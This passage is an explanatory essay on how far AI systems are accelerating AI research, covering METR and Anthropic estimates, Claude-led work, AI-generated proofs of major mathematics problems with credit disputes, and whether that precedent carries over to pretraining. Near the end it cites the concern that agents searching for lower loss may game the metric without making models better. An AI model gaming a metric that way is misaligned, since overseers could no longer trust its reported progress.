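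Outsiders cannot check how METR arrived at the 80%. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors. Much of what METR saw also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

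Anthropic's own estimates were close to METR's. In a public report in August, the company said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that Anthropic called an overall effect above two plausible in the private version of the report, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these figures.

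The blogger nostalgebraist proposes another cause in a LessWrong comment on METR's report (*nostalgebraist's Shortform*). OpenAI's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's showed no such jump until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled in speed. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which took effect a year later than at OpenAI. Nobody attributed OpenAI's earlier jump to AI assistance, because agents were not yet good enough.

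Epoch AI found independent support for the first half of this argument. Three of the four capability measures it examined accelerated at about the time reasoning models appeared. The fourth, a programming test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. METR's lower figure of 1.4 for the whole industry also fits nostalgebraist's explanation, because other developers had already sped up before October 2025.

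METR could still be right about AI's share. It thinks other causes were important in late 2025, and its 80% figure applies to the pace a year later. Reinforcement learning for reasoning might have started the acceleration and AI assistance might have kept it going. But the public benchmark trend would look the same if reinforcement learning had produced a single lasting gain, so the case for a large AI contribution depends mostly on evidence that METR saw and cannot publish.

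### What Claude led, and who chose the goals

Anthropic has also estimated how much of its AI research and development is led by its model Claude. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, it put the share at 26% in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude had the main role while people supervised, so the figure does not describe research without people. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and they may not reliably identify who steered a project.

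Claude's share of the work may also differ from its share of the progress. If Claude's 26% took no human time and people's time was the only limit, the company could do 1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35 times as much work. That is less than the 1.7 implied by METR's central figures, but AI also helps with work that people lead, which could make up the difference. The calculation assumes that each hour of work is worth the same, but the earlier history suggests that a few choices of method can matter more than years of tuning.

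Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in mid-2026, reports that Claude could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. Large gaps remained in its judgement about which goals to pursue, which results to trust and when to abandon an approach, so people still had a role in those decisions.

The company did find signs that this judgement was improving. Its researchers collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a person had taken an unproductive direction. They showed models only what had happened up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude model, which knew how the session had turned out, compared each answer with what the person had done. It preferred Opus 4.5's answer 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, released about five months later, 64% of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that the test favours the models,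 because the researchers chose moments when people had made a poor decision. The rise between the two models is better evidence than either figure alone, since all the models faced the same moments. Even so, the test covers only the choice of the next step in an investigation, which is a much narrower task than choosing what to investigate.

OpenAI's agents have improved on a similar scale. Huxiu reports that their unaided success rate on internal tasks lasting two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, though they still failed more than half the time. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such internal data with popular extrapolations from benchmarks. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task length is 33 times what agents can handle at OpenAI and 41 times what they can handle at Google. Real research seems to contain many difficulties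 that benchmarks leave out.

### Mathematics as the precedent

OpenAI forecasts more than AI assistance. Pachocki thinks a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining, similar to the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

Mathematics changed very quickly in 2026. On September 8, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) reports that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work by a single agent. In November, mathematicians at Anthropic working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

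*Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a December 2026 LessWrong post by djbinder, ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than had been resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a single year was four.

djbinder found no support for the idea that AI mostly succeeds at finding counterexamples, which can come from searching a huge number of cases. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The systems build long arguments as well as search for counterexamples.

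At the start of 2026, few people would have expected any of this so soon, so claims about what agents cannot do should be treated with caution. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) describes how progress on problems with checkable answers changed his mind. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November he expected AI systems to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months.

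### How far people had set the route

For the bitter lesson, it matters whether the agents found the methods for these proofs themselves or used ones that people had already found. This is disputed for the Navier–Stokes result. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, says OpenAI took up their method after hearing about the unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster had typed into its coding tool during the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

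People supplied the approach if Buckmaster is right, whereas if OpenAI is right, the agents reached it themselves or took it from published work. Either way, the agents turned it into a complete proof in under four days, which is strong evidence that they can execute a difficult plan but much weaker evidence that they can think of one. On November 20, Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, produced with heavy help from AI. Their result is stronger because it doesn't need an outside force, and Terence Tao describes it in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026).

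OpenAI drew a related complaint over its work on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force. In October it released a proof that the pure version of the theory is mathematically well defined in four dimensions, which is half of another Millennium Prize problem. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work the proof relies on.

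A proof can be original and still depend on earlier work, but these disputes make it hard to use the mathematical results as evidence that progress no longer needs human insight. An agent's decisive first step might have come from an idea that took people decades to develop. A fair assessment would have to separate the human contribution from the agent's, and nobody has done that for the 32 problems.

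### Does the precedent carry over to AI research?

An open problem in mathematics already has a stated goal, so the agents' task was to prove or disprove a known statement. People had spent decades deciding that the problems on djbinder's list were worth solving, and had often worked out which partial results would help. AI researchers, by contrast, have to decide for themselves which questions about training, data or architecture are worth pursuing.

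A computer can also check a proof with little computation. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI dates its proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus, to October 18 and the Lean version to the next day. A proof that passes is correct no matter how many other attempts failed, and 10,000 agents can try different approaches at the same time.

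Nobody can do 10,000 frontier training runs in parallel. A large run takes weeks or months, much longer than the 88 hours spent on Navier–Stokes, and the small trials a laboratory can do in bulk may rank methods wrongly. The number of ideas agents can generate is therefore growing much faster than the number a laboratory can test properly.

A supporter of the forecast can reply that falling loss is also a clear score. "Reach a lower loss with the same computation" is as well posed as most mathematical problems, so agents can start work without anyone choosing a new goal. It is an easier target than a proof in one respect. A checker gives no partial credit to a proof attempt that goes wrong at the last step, whereas loss measures even slight improvements, and a search can build on many of them. Agents did this in the speedrun. Laboratories can also fit scaling curves to moderate-sized runs,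 so they need to test only a few candidates at full size.

This reply makes a pretraining avalanche plausible, at least for improvements that show up at moderate scale. It would be strongest for data, where most of the work is trying different selections and measuring the results. Computation would still limit the pace, but METR found no obvious bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

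Pretraining loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning, which, as Kaplan points out, greatly improved models' abilities with almost no change in loss. A search that judged every idea by pretraining loss would have given the step from GPT-4o to o3, one of the most important advances of 2024, a score of about zero, because it came from what the model learned after pretraining. Kaplan also considers loss easy to game, and agents that search hard for lower loss are likely to find ways to reduce it that do not make models better.

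Somebody also had to choose prediction as the goal. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked John Schulman, Beren Millidge and Charlie O'Neill about automated research. According to Zhang Yaqi's *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, O'Neill distinguished research with a measurable target from open-ended science, where nobody can specify the target beforehand. His example was the origin of GPT. DeepMind was trying to reach general intelligence through games when Alec Radford at OpenAI chose to train a network to predict the next token in a large body of text. No score that people were then optimising would have led to that choice.

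Anthropic agrees with Clark that such ideas are rare, and thinks they arrive years apart. If so, agents could speed up AI progress a great deal before anyone needs another. O'Neill worries that the current methods might later stop producing gains before AI systems can invent their replacement, and that progress would then stall until somebody did.
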